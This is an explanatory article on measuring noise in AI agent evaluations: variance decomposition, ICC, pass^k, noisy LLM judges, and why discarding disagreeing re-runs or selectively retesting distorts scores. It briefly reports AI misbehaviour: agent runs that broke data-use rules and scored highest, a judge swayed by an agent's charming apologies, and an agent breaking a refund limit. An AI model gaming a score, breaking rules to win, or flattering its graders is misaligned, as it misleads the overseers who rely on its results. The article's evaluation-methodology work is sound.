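For each scenario, the agent has some chance p of passing, and the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). This is zero if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0.25 if it passes half the time. The average over all the scenarios is the within-task variance, σ_w². Two runs of a scenario give different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), so the shop can estimate σ_w² as half the share of scenarios whose verdicts changed. Verdicts changed on 11 of its 50 scenarios, or 22%, which gives an estimate of 0.11.

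The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much p differs between scenarios. For pass-or-fail results, the two variances add up to the average score multiplied by one minus the average score. The shop's average over both days is 69%, so the total is about 0.21 and σ_b² is about 0.10.

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get over an endless supply of similar scenarios. For n scenarios with T runs each, it is

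standard error = √(σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (n × T))

With one run per scenario, the standard error is √(0.10 / 50 + 0.11 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the score, so the first day's 72% is compatible with a true score from 59% to 85%.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Conversations in total | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
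| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.5 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 2.9 |

Repeats reduce only the second term. However often the shop runs its 50 scenarios, the standard error can't fall below √(0.10 / 50), or 4.5 points. Running 250 different scenarios once each would lower it to 2.9 points, with the same number of runs as repeating the 50 scenarios five times.

A common mistake is to treat five runs of 50 scenarios as 250 independent results and report a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 4.9. Miller warns against this. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a workshop paper from AAAI 2026 by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, also warns against it but recommends a formula that treats repeated runs as independent.

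New scenarios help only if they differ enough from each other. If a tester expands ten seed instructions into 25 scenarios each, scenarios from the same seed will probably tend to pass or fail together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

Repeated runs help more when the shop compares two versions of its agent. If both versions face the same scenarios, a hard scenario lowers both scores, so much of the between-task variance cancels out of the difference. In the best case, where each scenario is equally hard for both versions, the difference has a standard error of 6.6 points with one run each and 3.0 with five. If each version faced its own 50 scenarios, the standard errors would be 9.2 and 7.0 points. The difference between two runs of an unchanged agent also has a standard error of 6.6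 points, so the shop's six-point drop is quite ordinary.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, turns the two variances into a single number:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks. For the shop, the variance between tasks is 0.10 and the total variance is 0.21, so the ICC is 0.10 / 0.21, or 0.48. The ICC would be 1 if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, and 0 if it had the same chance of passing every task.

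Mustahsan and colleagues measured it on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tools, by running GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question. The within-task variances below follow from their published figures:

| GAIA level | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-4o σ_w² | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC | GPT-5 σ_w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
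| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |

At Level 3, GPT-5's results on a given question changed more from run to run than GPT-4o's, with twice the within-task variance. Its ICC was also twice as high, which the paper cites as evidence that GPT-5 is more consistent. But GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed nearly every question at that level, which left little difference between questions.

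A higher ICC doesn't always mean a better agent, which is a problem for Mustahsan and colleagues' advice to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC improves too. An agent that passes every task 95% of the time has an ICC of 0, while one that always passes half the tasks and always fails the others has an ICC of 1. Most customers would prefer the first agent. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting the within-task variance, which is the better measure of consistency.

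On FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of eight model setups, at 77%, and the lowest ICC, at 0.50. Its within-task variance was higher than that of GPT-4o with search, so it really was less consistent here. These figures include some noise from outside the agent, because a model judged the answers and runs longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong.

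An ICC based on few runs tends to be too high because chance makes tasks look more different from one another than they are. GPT-4o's ICC at Level 3 was 0.43 after two runs and 0.30 after 64. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the estimate settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

### How much do agent tests vary in practice?

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents 60,000 times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, testing every setup ten times. The best and worst scores for the same setup were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. They estimate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

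An agent's overall score can stay nearly the same from run to run while its results on individual tasks change. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took*, a blog post from a company that sells evaluation tools, compares two runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified. The scores were 70.6% and 72.8%, but 53 of the 500 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. In *AgentLens* (2026), the scores from five runs of a coding agent had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and persona passed in some runs and failed in others. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports an expense-reimbursement task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

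An agent's score on a single task can vary between runs without changing the ranking, if the agents' overall scores are far enough apart. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), an agent's reward on a single task typically varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points, but the top two agents and the last one kept their places in all three rounds. Some agents are also much more consistent than others. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 computer tasks five times. It got full marks every time on 42 of them and never got full marks on six.

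A company that wants an agent for one job can't average over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. They scored each program by how often it rated a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the six combinations spanned only 0.0095. When two combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

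Models are harder to rank reliably than complete agents, because a model may do well in one agent's software and badly in another's. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and rated the reliability of their rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored 0.94 to 0.99, and rankings of the underlying models scored 0.15 to 0.84. Even adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1, because the benchmarks had tested each model with so few kinds of agent software.

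The shop avoids this problem because it tests a complete agent, but its simulated customer could limit it in the same way. If one model plays all the customers, even 1,000 scenarios will reflect that model's habits.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. If the refund agent respects the $100 limit in 90% of independent runs, its chance of doing so in all of eight runs is 0.9^8, or 43%, so it has a 57% chance of breaking the limit at least once. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time.

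Neither measure can be calculated from the average alone. Suppose two agents both average 70% on 50 scenarios. One always passes the same 35 and always fails the other 15, so its pass^8 is 70%. The other has a 70% chance of passing each scenario, so its pass^8 is 6%. Real agents fall between these two. LayerLens reports that the best agent on Thinkingbox, Microsoft's test of 507 business workflows, passed 65% of them on a single attempt and 25% on all 20 attempts. If all the workflows had been equally hard for it, it would have passed almost none of them 20 times in a row.

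Researchers calculate pass^k in different ways. If an agent passes a scenario in four of five runs, Bogavelli and colleagues estimate its chance of passing five in a row as 0.8^5, or 33%. The formula Bjarnason and colleagues use would give an estimate of zero, because the agent failed one of the five runs.

Keeping the best of several attempts can also reward cheating. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, and those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. When the researchers rejected the 10 runs before choosing the best, the best of three attempts was still reliably better than a single attempt.

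### Can a noisy judge still pick the better agent?

A judge that often gets individual conversations wrong may still be good enough to compare two agents. Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, makes this argument for TensorZero, a company that makes software for building agents. He writes the judge's score for a conversation as V = S + ε, where S is the score the conversation deserves and ε is the judge's error. For agents A and B, the average scores over many conversations then differ by

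V_A − V_B = (S_A − S_B) + (ε_A − ε_B)

If the judge's average error is the same for both agents, the last bracket is zero, and with enough conversations the test will rank the agents correctly. This holds even if the judge is far too harsh, as long as it is equally harsh with both.

Mishler tested whether averaging makes a judge's scores more reliable, using 25 agents on each of five tasks. On the word game Wordle, the judge's scores for individual games by the same agent had a correlation of only 0.41 with the real results. When each agent's scores were averaged, the correlation was 0.96, and the judge picked the better of two agents 87% of the time. On two other tasks, it picked the better agent only 64% of the time, so averaging doesn't make every judge reliable.

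Averaging also can't remove a bias that favours one agent. Suppose agent A handles 75% of conversations properly and agent B handles 70%. One judge gets every fifth verdict wrong at random, so it passes 65% of A's conversations and 62% of B's. A second judge is always right about A, but B's charming apologies lead it to pass 78% of B's conversations. These are the chances that each judge puts A ahead:

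| Conversations per agent | Judge with random errors | Judge biased towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 0.02% |

With more data, the first judge becomes almost certain to reach the right answer, but the second becomes almost certain to reach the wrong one. Li's coding judges had this kind of bias, as they accepted more of the stronger agents' failed repairs.

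Simulated customers can be biased too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes how a persona based on a real conversation can include the customer's annoyance with the old agent as a permanent trait. The simulated customer then keeps asking the new agent for corrections, however good its work is. If the shop bases its personas on complaints about its current agent, it could reject a better replacement, and repeating the test wouldn't remove this bias.

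### Finding the source by replaying a run

To reduce the noise, the shop needs to know which part of the test produces it. It can save each stage of a run and repeat only what comes afterwards:

1. Score the same saved transcripts again. Any change comes from the judge.
2. Keep the scenarios, but repeat the conversations and score them. This adds variation from the agent, the simulated customer and the servers.
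3. Have the tester write new scenarios from the same seed instructions. This adds the tester's choices.

Suppose the shop scores conversations out of ten and finds a variance of 0.4 when it repeats only the judging, 1.6 when it also repeats the conversations, and 2.5 when the tester writes new scenarios as well. The judge contributes 0.4, the conversations 1.2 and the new scenarios 0.9. A perfectly consistent judge would remove only 16% of the total variance. The shop should repeat the judging on a range of transcripts, because a judge that is consistent on clear cases may be erratic on borderline ones.

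To separate the agent's variation from the simulated customer's, the shop can cut a saved conversation just after the customer suggests two payments and have the agent write its next reply 20 times. Everything before that reply is the same, so any differences come from the agent and the servers it runs on. To test the simulated customer in the same way, the shop can cut the conversation one message earlier and have the simulator write the customer's next message 20 times. Replaying the customer's old messages would fail for the same reason as any fixed script.

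Most studies that separate these sources of noise find more in the agent's work than in the judging. Bogavelli and colleagues attribute 40% to 80% of the variance in judged scores to differences between repeated conversations and 5.5% to 37.5% to the judge. They describe the first share as the agent's behaviour, but it also includes variation from the simulated caller. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) likewise recommends spending money on new answers instead of on judging the same answers again. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained some of the programs their agents had delivered, and the scores changed by only about 0.0002, so almost none of the variation in scores came from the scoring.

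*The Verification Horizon* (2026) found an exception in tests of web pages written by two models. Claude Opus 4.7's scores varied more when the model wrote a new page than when the judge scored the same page again. The reverse was true for a Qwen model. But the judge scored each saved page only about five times, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

When the judge is the main source of noise, averaging several verdicts helps. Scale AI used three judges with differently worded prompts and cut the variance by at least half. But halving the variance shrinks the typical swing by only about 30%, so a 15% swing would fall to about 11%. Scale AI wants to detect improvements of about 5%, which would still be difficult without more conversations or more judges.

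Having one judge score the same transcript repeatedly measures how much its scores vary, but not whether they are biased. *CyclicJudge* (2026) has several judges score the same transcripts and compares each judge's average with the overall average. This can reveal a judge that is unusually harsh or lenient, but not a mistake that all the judges share.

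## Should a result be thrown out when a re-run differs sharply?

The shop's two runs scored 72% and 66%, a difference of six points. The shop could adopt a discard rule, running every test twice and throwing out the result if the two scores differ by more than a set limit. With a limit of five points, it would reject both scores and start again with a new pair of runs.

Throwing out a result because a re-run differs sharply doesn't seem to be standard practice anywhere. Published protocols for agent tests exclude runs because something broke, not because two scores differ. Some teams may still discard results because of a score difference alone, without recording that they did.

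The nearest published rule also compares two runs, but discards neither. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) tested a system that answers 500 questions about a user's past chats. The paper's rule, set in advance, was to report a headline score only if two full runs agreed. If one run scored above the rival score of 478 and the other below it, the paper would give the spread instead. The runs scored 479 and 475, so the paper reports 477 ± 2, where the 2 is just half the difference between them.

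In another pair of runs, in which a different model answered the questions, the two runs disagreed on eight questions. To settle these, Chanhnourack asked each one three more times and took the majority of the five verdicts. The paper withdraws that result because the method gave both runs the same verdict on those questions, which guaranteed that they would agree.

### When discarding helps

Suppose an agent's true score is 70 out of 100, but 5% of runs crash partway and score only 20. The average score is 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 20, or 67.5, which is 2.5 points too low. If one run of a pair crashes, the scores differ by about 50 points, so any reasonable limit on the difference will throw the pair out. The only crashed runs left are in pairs where both runs crashed, about one pair in 400, and the error shrinks from 2.5 points to less than 0.2.

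A crash usually leaves better evidence than a low score, such as an error message or a transcript that stops in the middle. A developer who looks for that evidence can find the crash after a single run without having to throw out the healthy run.

Several benchmarks separate infrastructure failures from the model's own failures. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures how much written instructions called skills help agents, re-runs or flags runs interrupted by network faults, refused software licences and similar problems, and never counts them against the model. If a setup keeps failing like this, it is reported as not comparable. Solace's *Reading Results*, the guide to a commercial tool, describes a similar approach. When a trial ends early, the tool records the reason, leaves the trial out of the scores and marks the whole run as completed with warnings.

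*Async-RBench* (2026), which tests how agents cope when results from helper agents arrive late or out of order, has the clearest rules for discarding a run. The researchers exclude or repeat a run only for a documented infrastructure fault, never for a low score. The new run replaces the old one, and they never pick the best of several valid attempts. When people checked a sample of 405 run records by hand, they agreed with the automated scorer on 96.6% of the items, and every disagreement came from an infrastructure fault. The researchers then searched all their runs for the same faults and repeated every affected one.

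Even justified exclusions can distort a score if there are many of them. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench, leaves out about 27% of trials because of infrastructure errors. If an agent passes 60% of the remaining trials, its pass rate over all of them could be anywhere from 44% to 71%, depending on the missing results. Those extremes are unlikely, but the missing trials may not be typical, since an agent that uses too much memory can crash its own environment. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), 70 of 627 planned outputs were missing. A model that had failed to produce an output for one prompt was more likely to fail on that prompt again, so the analysis slightly favoured models that produce outputs more reliably.

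*Benchmarks as Software* keeps the runs that hit the time limit, which seems right, because being slow is often the agent's fault. It grades whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8% of these runs pass.

Excluding runs because of the simulated user's errors raises a similar problem. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong, based on a reading of all 1,910 exchanges with it. The paper excludes a run only if the error could have changed the result on a criterion that the agent failed. This rule keeps undeserved passes, but it did little harm here, because excluding every run with such an error moved no agent's score by more than 2 points.

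### What the rule does to healthy runs

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, on a harness that never crashes. Its score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.58 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 6.5 points, so a rule that rejects pairs of runs more than five points apart would reject about 40% of pairs, although nothing is wrong with them. Even if 5% of runs did crash, only about one rejected pair in five would contain a crash.

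You might hope that the surviving pairs are at least more accurate, but they aren't. Call the two scores X and Y. Their average depends on X + Y, while the rule looks only at X − Y, and

cov(X + Y, X − Y) = var(X) − var(Y) = 0

because both runs have the same variance. If the noise follows a normal distribution, as it nearly does here, a covariance of zero means that the sum and the difference are independent. Knowing that two scores are close together therefore tells you nothing about whether their average is right. Two lucky runs that both score 76 agree perfectly, and both are six points too high.

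The rule also wastes data, since it typically keeps only six of ten runs. The average of six runs has a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the average of all ten. The calculation is different when some runs crash, because the noise is then far from normal and a large difference suggests that one of the scores is bad.

For rare failures, throwing out results that differ sharply on a re-run makes the estimated failure rate too low. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in an average of one conversation out of 100, and each run has 100 conversations. If testers accept only pairs of runs with the same number of dangerous acts, the accepted runs will average about 0.7 dangerous acts each instead of 1, because pairs with none in either run are much more common than pairs with three in each.

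A large difference between runs can also reflect a real change. If the model's provider updates it overnight, the agent may get worse even though the shop changed nothing, and discarding both runs would hide this. Runlayer, a commercial product, can replay an agent's past runs with their original settings and compare the new results with the old ones, which is meant to catch such changes. The disagreement may also be worth studying. The 2.4-point gap between Bousetouane's two harnesses came from a real disagreement over whether a story could leak a customer's card details, and discarding the results would have hidden it.

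### Throwing out tasks instead of runs

A milder version of the rule, which keeps both runs but drops the tasks on which they disagree, is worse. The agent with a 70% chance of passing each task passes a given task in both runs with probability 0.7², or 0.49, and fails it in both with probability 0.3², or 0.09. The runs therefore agree on 58% of the tasks, and dropping the rest raises the agent's score from 70% to 0.49 / 0.58, or 84%.

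Throwing out results when a re-run differs sharply pushes scores away from 50%, which exaggerates differences between agents. Agents with true scores of 60% and 70% would get 69% and 84%, so a ten-point gap would become a 15-point gap.

In real tests, some tasks are always easy or always hard for the agent, which can make the distortion much smaller. LayerLens compared two runs on SWE-bench Verified, with scores of 70.6% and 72.8%. The verdicts agreed on 447 tasks, of which the agent passed 332, or 74.3%. The distortion is much larger in *AgentLens*, where a coding agent's results were inconsistent on 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and persona. Of the other 16, it always passed 15 and always failed one, so dropping the inconsistent ones would give it a score of 94%.

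Those 16 inconsistent combinations are probably the ones its developer most needs to see, because a difference between two runs of the same task is information about the agent. Princeton's *Key Findings*, from a project that compares agents, reports that agents often fail at tasks they can solve.

Some vendors suggest removing unstable judges instead. LayerLens' *Detect and remove flaky scorers* recommends running the same evaluation three times and fixing or replacing any judge whose verdicts vary a lot on identical inputs. This is reasonable if the judge's inputs are identical. But if the agent also runs again, its behaviour will change, and a good judge should change its verdicts accordingly.

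### Re-running only the bad results

Re-running a test only when the score is disappointing makes a real drop easier to miss. Suppose the shop's new version has a true score of 65, down from 70, and the shop raises an alarm whenever a run scores below 65. A single run misses the drop about half the time. If the shop repeats the test after every alarm and believes the second score, it also misses the drop when the first run scores below 65 and the second doesn't, which happens about a quarter of the time. The chance of missing the drop therefore rises from about one half to about three quarters.

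In return, false alarms fall from about 14% to about 2% for an agent whose true score is still 70. This can be a fair trade, and it's less wasteful than it looks, because even if the shop always ran the test twice, averaged the scores and set its alarm to give the same 2% of false alarms, it would still miss the drop about 70% of the time. The danger is that the shop may not realise it has switched to a more lenient test.

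Selective re-running also inflates the shop's reported score. If the shop repeats every run that scores below 70 and keeps the new score even if it is lower, an agent with a true score of 70 will average 71.8. If it always runs the test twice and keeps the better score, the average is 72.6.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) compares the best of four attempts with the average of the four in 76 combinations of model, software and benchmark. The best was higher in all 76, which is expected because it can't be lower than the average. In one case the gap was 19.4 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after looking at the results.

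### What programmers do with flaky tests

Programmers have long faced a version of this problem with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. They usually respond by running the test again.

*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chromium, the open-source browser project, handles re-runs. When a test fails, the system repeats it up to five times. If it fails every time, the system reports a fault and blocks the new version. If it passes even once, the system labels it flaky and carries on. The system does not repeat tests that pass the first time.

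This makes some sense for ordinary software but much less for agents. Programmers often expect the same code to do the same thing every time, so if a test gives different results, the test or the machine it runs on may well be at fault. An agent's behaviour really does vary. Suppose the refund agent breaks the $100 limit in half of its conversations. Under Chromium's rule, testers would learn of this only if the agent broke the limit six times in a row, which has a probability of 1.6%. If it broke the limit in nine conversations out of ten, they would still miss the problem almost half the time.

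Flaky tests also find real faults. Haben and colleagues studied 10,000 versions of Chromium, spanning about nine months and 1.8 million test failures. Tests that had been flaky at some other time caught more than a third of the faults introduced by new code. The researchers also tried software that predicts which tests are flaky. Of the tests it flagged, 99.2% were flaky, but ignoring them would have meant dismissing 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults.

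The study probably understates the problem, because it counts a failure as a real fault only if the test failed on every attempt. A bug that appears one time in three would usually be counted as flakiness. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), based on interviews with developers, describes such a case, in which a memory fault made some tests fail at random and turned up at customers' sites.

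Repeated failure isn't a perfect guide either. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study in which about half of the flaky tests failed persistently when run separately from the rest of the suite. It also cites research on the Firefox browser, where users reported many more crashes after developers ignored flaky test failures.

### Disputed essays

When two markers disagree about an essay, examiners usually get another opinion. Hill (2001) describes this as adjudication, in which someone rereads the essay. Examiners can choose how much disagreement triggers a rereading. In Pennsylvania, where markers scored each essay on five criteria, one option was to reread after any disagreement, and another was to reread only if the totals differed by three points or more. Rereading after any disagreement gives more accurate scores but takes more work.

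The GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, has used a similar system with a computer as a check. According to ETS (2014), which runs the test, one person marks the essay and a program also scores it. If the two scores differ too much, a second person marks the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human marks. If those marks are more than a point apart, the essay gets another human reading.

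Asking another judge to score a saved transcript can settle an argument about what the agent did, much as a third marker can read the same essay as the first two. Running the agent again is more like asking the student to write a new essay, and a better new essay doesn't necessarily mean the old one was marked wrongly.

Extra readings can also be unfair if only some students get them. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* describes two students who write similar essays in an exam where only 20% of answers get a second marker. One essay gets a 0 from one marker and a 1 from the other, and a supervisor settles on a 1. If the other essay has only one marker, who gives it a 0, there is no disagreement to prompt a review. Testing can be unfair to agents in the same way when a developer repeats only the results that look wrong.

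### What laboratories do

Laboratories have a written procedure for handling two measurements that disagree. Part 6 of ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), sets it out. The standard is still in force, although ISO plans to revise it, and the Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition in 2003.

The laboratory first needs to know the method's repeatability standard deviation, σ_r, which is how much results vary when the same people measure the same thing with the same equipment. Two results should differ by no more than

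r = 2.8 × σ_r

The 2.8 is 1.96 × √2, rounded, so two sound measurements will differ by more than the limit only about 5% of the time. For the agent with a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, σ_r is 4.58 points and the limit is 12.8. The shop's repeated runs use the same 50 scenarios, so only the within-task variance of 0.11 matters. That gives a σ_r of √(0.11 / 50), or 4.7 points, and a limit of about 13, well above the shop's six-point difference.

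If two results are further apart than this and measuring is cheap, the laboratory takes two more. If all four lie within 3.6 × σ_r of each other, it reports their average, and otherwise their median. For the agent with 100 tasks, that second limit is 16.5 points:

| First two scores | Two more scores | Range of all four | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 and 66 | not needed | not applicable | average, 69 |
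| 76 and 62 | 71 and 69 | 14 | average, 69.5 |
| 72 and 20 | 71 and 69 | 52 | median, 70 |

In the last row, the score of 20 barely changes the median, so the laboratory gets the main benefit of a discard rule without discarding anything. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), Part 5 of the same standard, extends this idea with methods for estimating a measurement's precision without excluding outliers.

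Part 6 also recommends looking for the cause of any result that seems wrong, and allows that abandoning the data might sometimes be better than reporting a median. The rule is meant for measurements on a continuous scale with a well-known standard deviation, so applying it to a percentage of passed tasks is an approximation, and a poor one when the test has only a few tasks.

American drug regulators have more experience with people who repeat tests until they pass. In *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and objects to it. The guidance, which isn't legally binding, recommends that companies fix the maximum number of retests in advance. If an investigation finds no laboratory error, a company has no scientific basis for replacing a failing result with a passing one and should report both.

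The same guidance does contain a kind of discard rule. If a laboratory measures one sample several times to get a single result, its written method should limit how far the measurements may differ, based on the method's known variability. If they exceed that limit, the laboratory shouldn't use them.

This works because the sample is supposed to be uniform, so measurements that disagree suggest a problem with the measuring. When regulators want to know whether every tablet in a batch contains the right amount of the drug, the guidance rules out outlier tests, because an odd result may be an accurate measurement of an odd tablet. An agent is much more like the batch of tablets than the uniform sample. If it obeys the refund limit on Monday and breaks it on Tuesday, both results may be accurate.

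The FDA also shows why averages aren't enough. Suppose a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of the stated amount. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, and so do results of 80%, 85% and 105%. The first set suggests that the drug is slightly weak, and the second suggests that the test may not be reliable.

### A 33-point gain that disappeared

The case for re-running surprising results is strongest when the test is tiny. Bob (2026), in *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate*, wrote about a coding agent with a collection of more than 130 "lessons", notes that are supposed to improve its work. With the lessons, the agent passed all nine scenarios in a test. Without them, it passed six. Bob published this as a gain of 33 percentage points and repeated the comparison twice the next day:

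| Trial | Passed with lessons | Passed without lessons | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | +33 |
| Second | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 0 |
| Third | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 0 |

Bob then published a second post with all three results and concluded that the effect was probably close to zero. The three scenarios that had made the difference were already known to give inconsistent results. But if the agent had an even chance of passing each one, it would pass all three with the lessons and fail all three without them only 1 time in 64. Luck is still a plausible explanation, particularly when someone runs many experiments, but the lessons may also have a small real effect.

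A rule that discards conflicting results would have rejected the first two trials. If Bob had then used only the two trials that agreed, the measured gain would have been exactly zero. The average of all three, a gain of 11 points with a very large uncertainty, is a more honest summary. Bob suggests running at least ten trials to detect an effect of 10 to 15 points. If every scenario is about equally hard, ten is barely enough, because the standard error would still be five or six points.

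*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a similar discovery in tests of AI code review. The researchers were studying a second round of review, which had changed only two or three units, but two runs with the same stored prompts differed by 6 of 24. The researchers reported the mismatch and scaled back their claim. Discarding the runs for disagreeing would have removed their best evidence that the effect was too small for the test to measure.

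### A protocol for re-runs

The shop can get the benefits of re-running with four rules:

1. **Decide before the test what can exclude a run.** The list might include a provider outage, a broken mock tool and a simulated customer that ignores its brief. A low score doesn't belong on it, and neither does a large delta. The shop should also decide how many runs it will do and what result would stop a release.
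2. **Apply the list to good and bad results alike.** The person who checks the runs for these faults should preferably not see the scores. If the shop discovers a new kind of fault, it should search every run for it, as the *Async-RBench* researchers did.
3. **Report every run.** This includes the excluded ones, with the reasons. If the shop makes an exception, it should give the result with and without it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) does this for 17 failed calls to a judge that the researchers repeated after saving their first analysis. The main result was the same either way.
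4. **Investigate large deltas.** If two runs differ by more than 2.8 × σ_r, the shop should run the test twice more and read the transcripts of the scenarios whose verdicts changed.

The last rule needs an estimate of σ_r, and the spread of three scores gives a poor one. With only three runs, the true value could be from half to six times the estimate. Counting the scenarios whose verdicts change between two runs, as the shop did, uses far more of the data.

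Teams that test many versions can save money by repeating only some of them. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), running everything three times would have cost about $7,500. The researchers ran each unmodified agent three times to measure the noise, and ran most of the modified versions only once. This assumes a modification doesn't make the agent more erratic, so they repeated some of the modified versions to check. When runs are cheap, repeating everything and reporting the range is simpler. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) does this with four to eight runs per model, so nobody has to choose which run to report.

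Suppose the shop later gets scores of 72% and 54%. The 18-point difference is over its limit of 13, so it runs the test twice more and gets 70% and 68%. If the transcripts show that the mock order database was missing half its orders during the 54% run, the shop can exclude that run, because a broken mock tool is on its list. It should then check whether the same fault affected the other three runs.

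If the harness worked properly, the 54% score counts. The four scores are too far apart for ISO's rule to allow an average, so the shop reports the median of 69% along with all four scores. Before releasing the agent, the shop should find out what the agent did in the bad run, since it could do the same with real customers.
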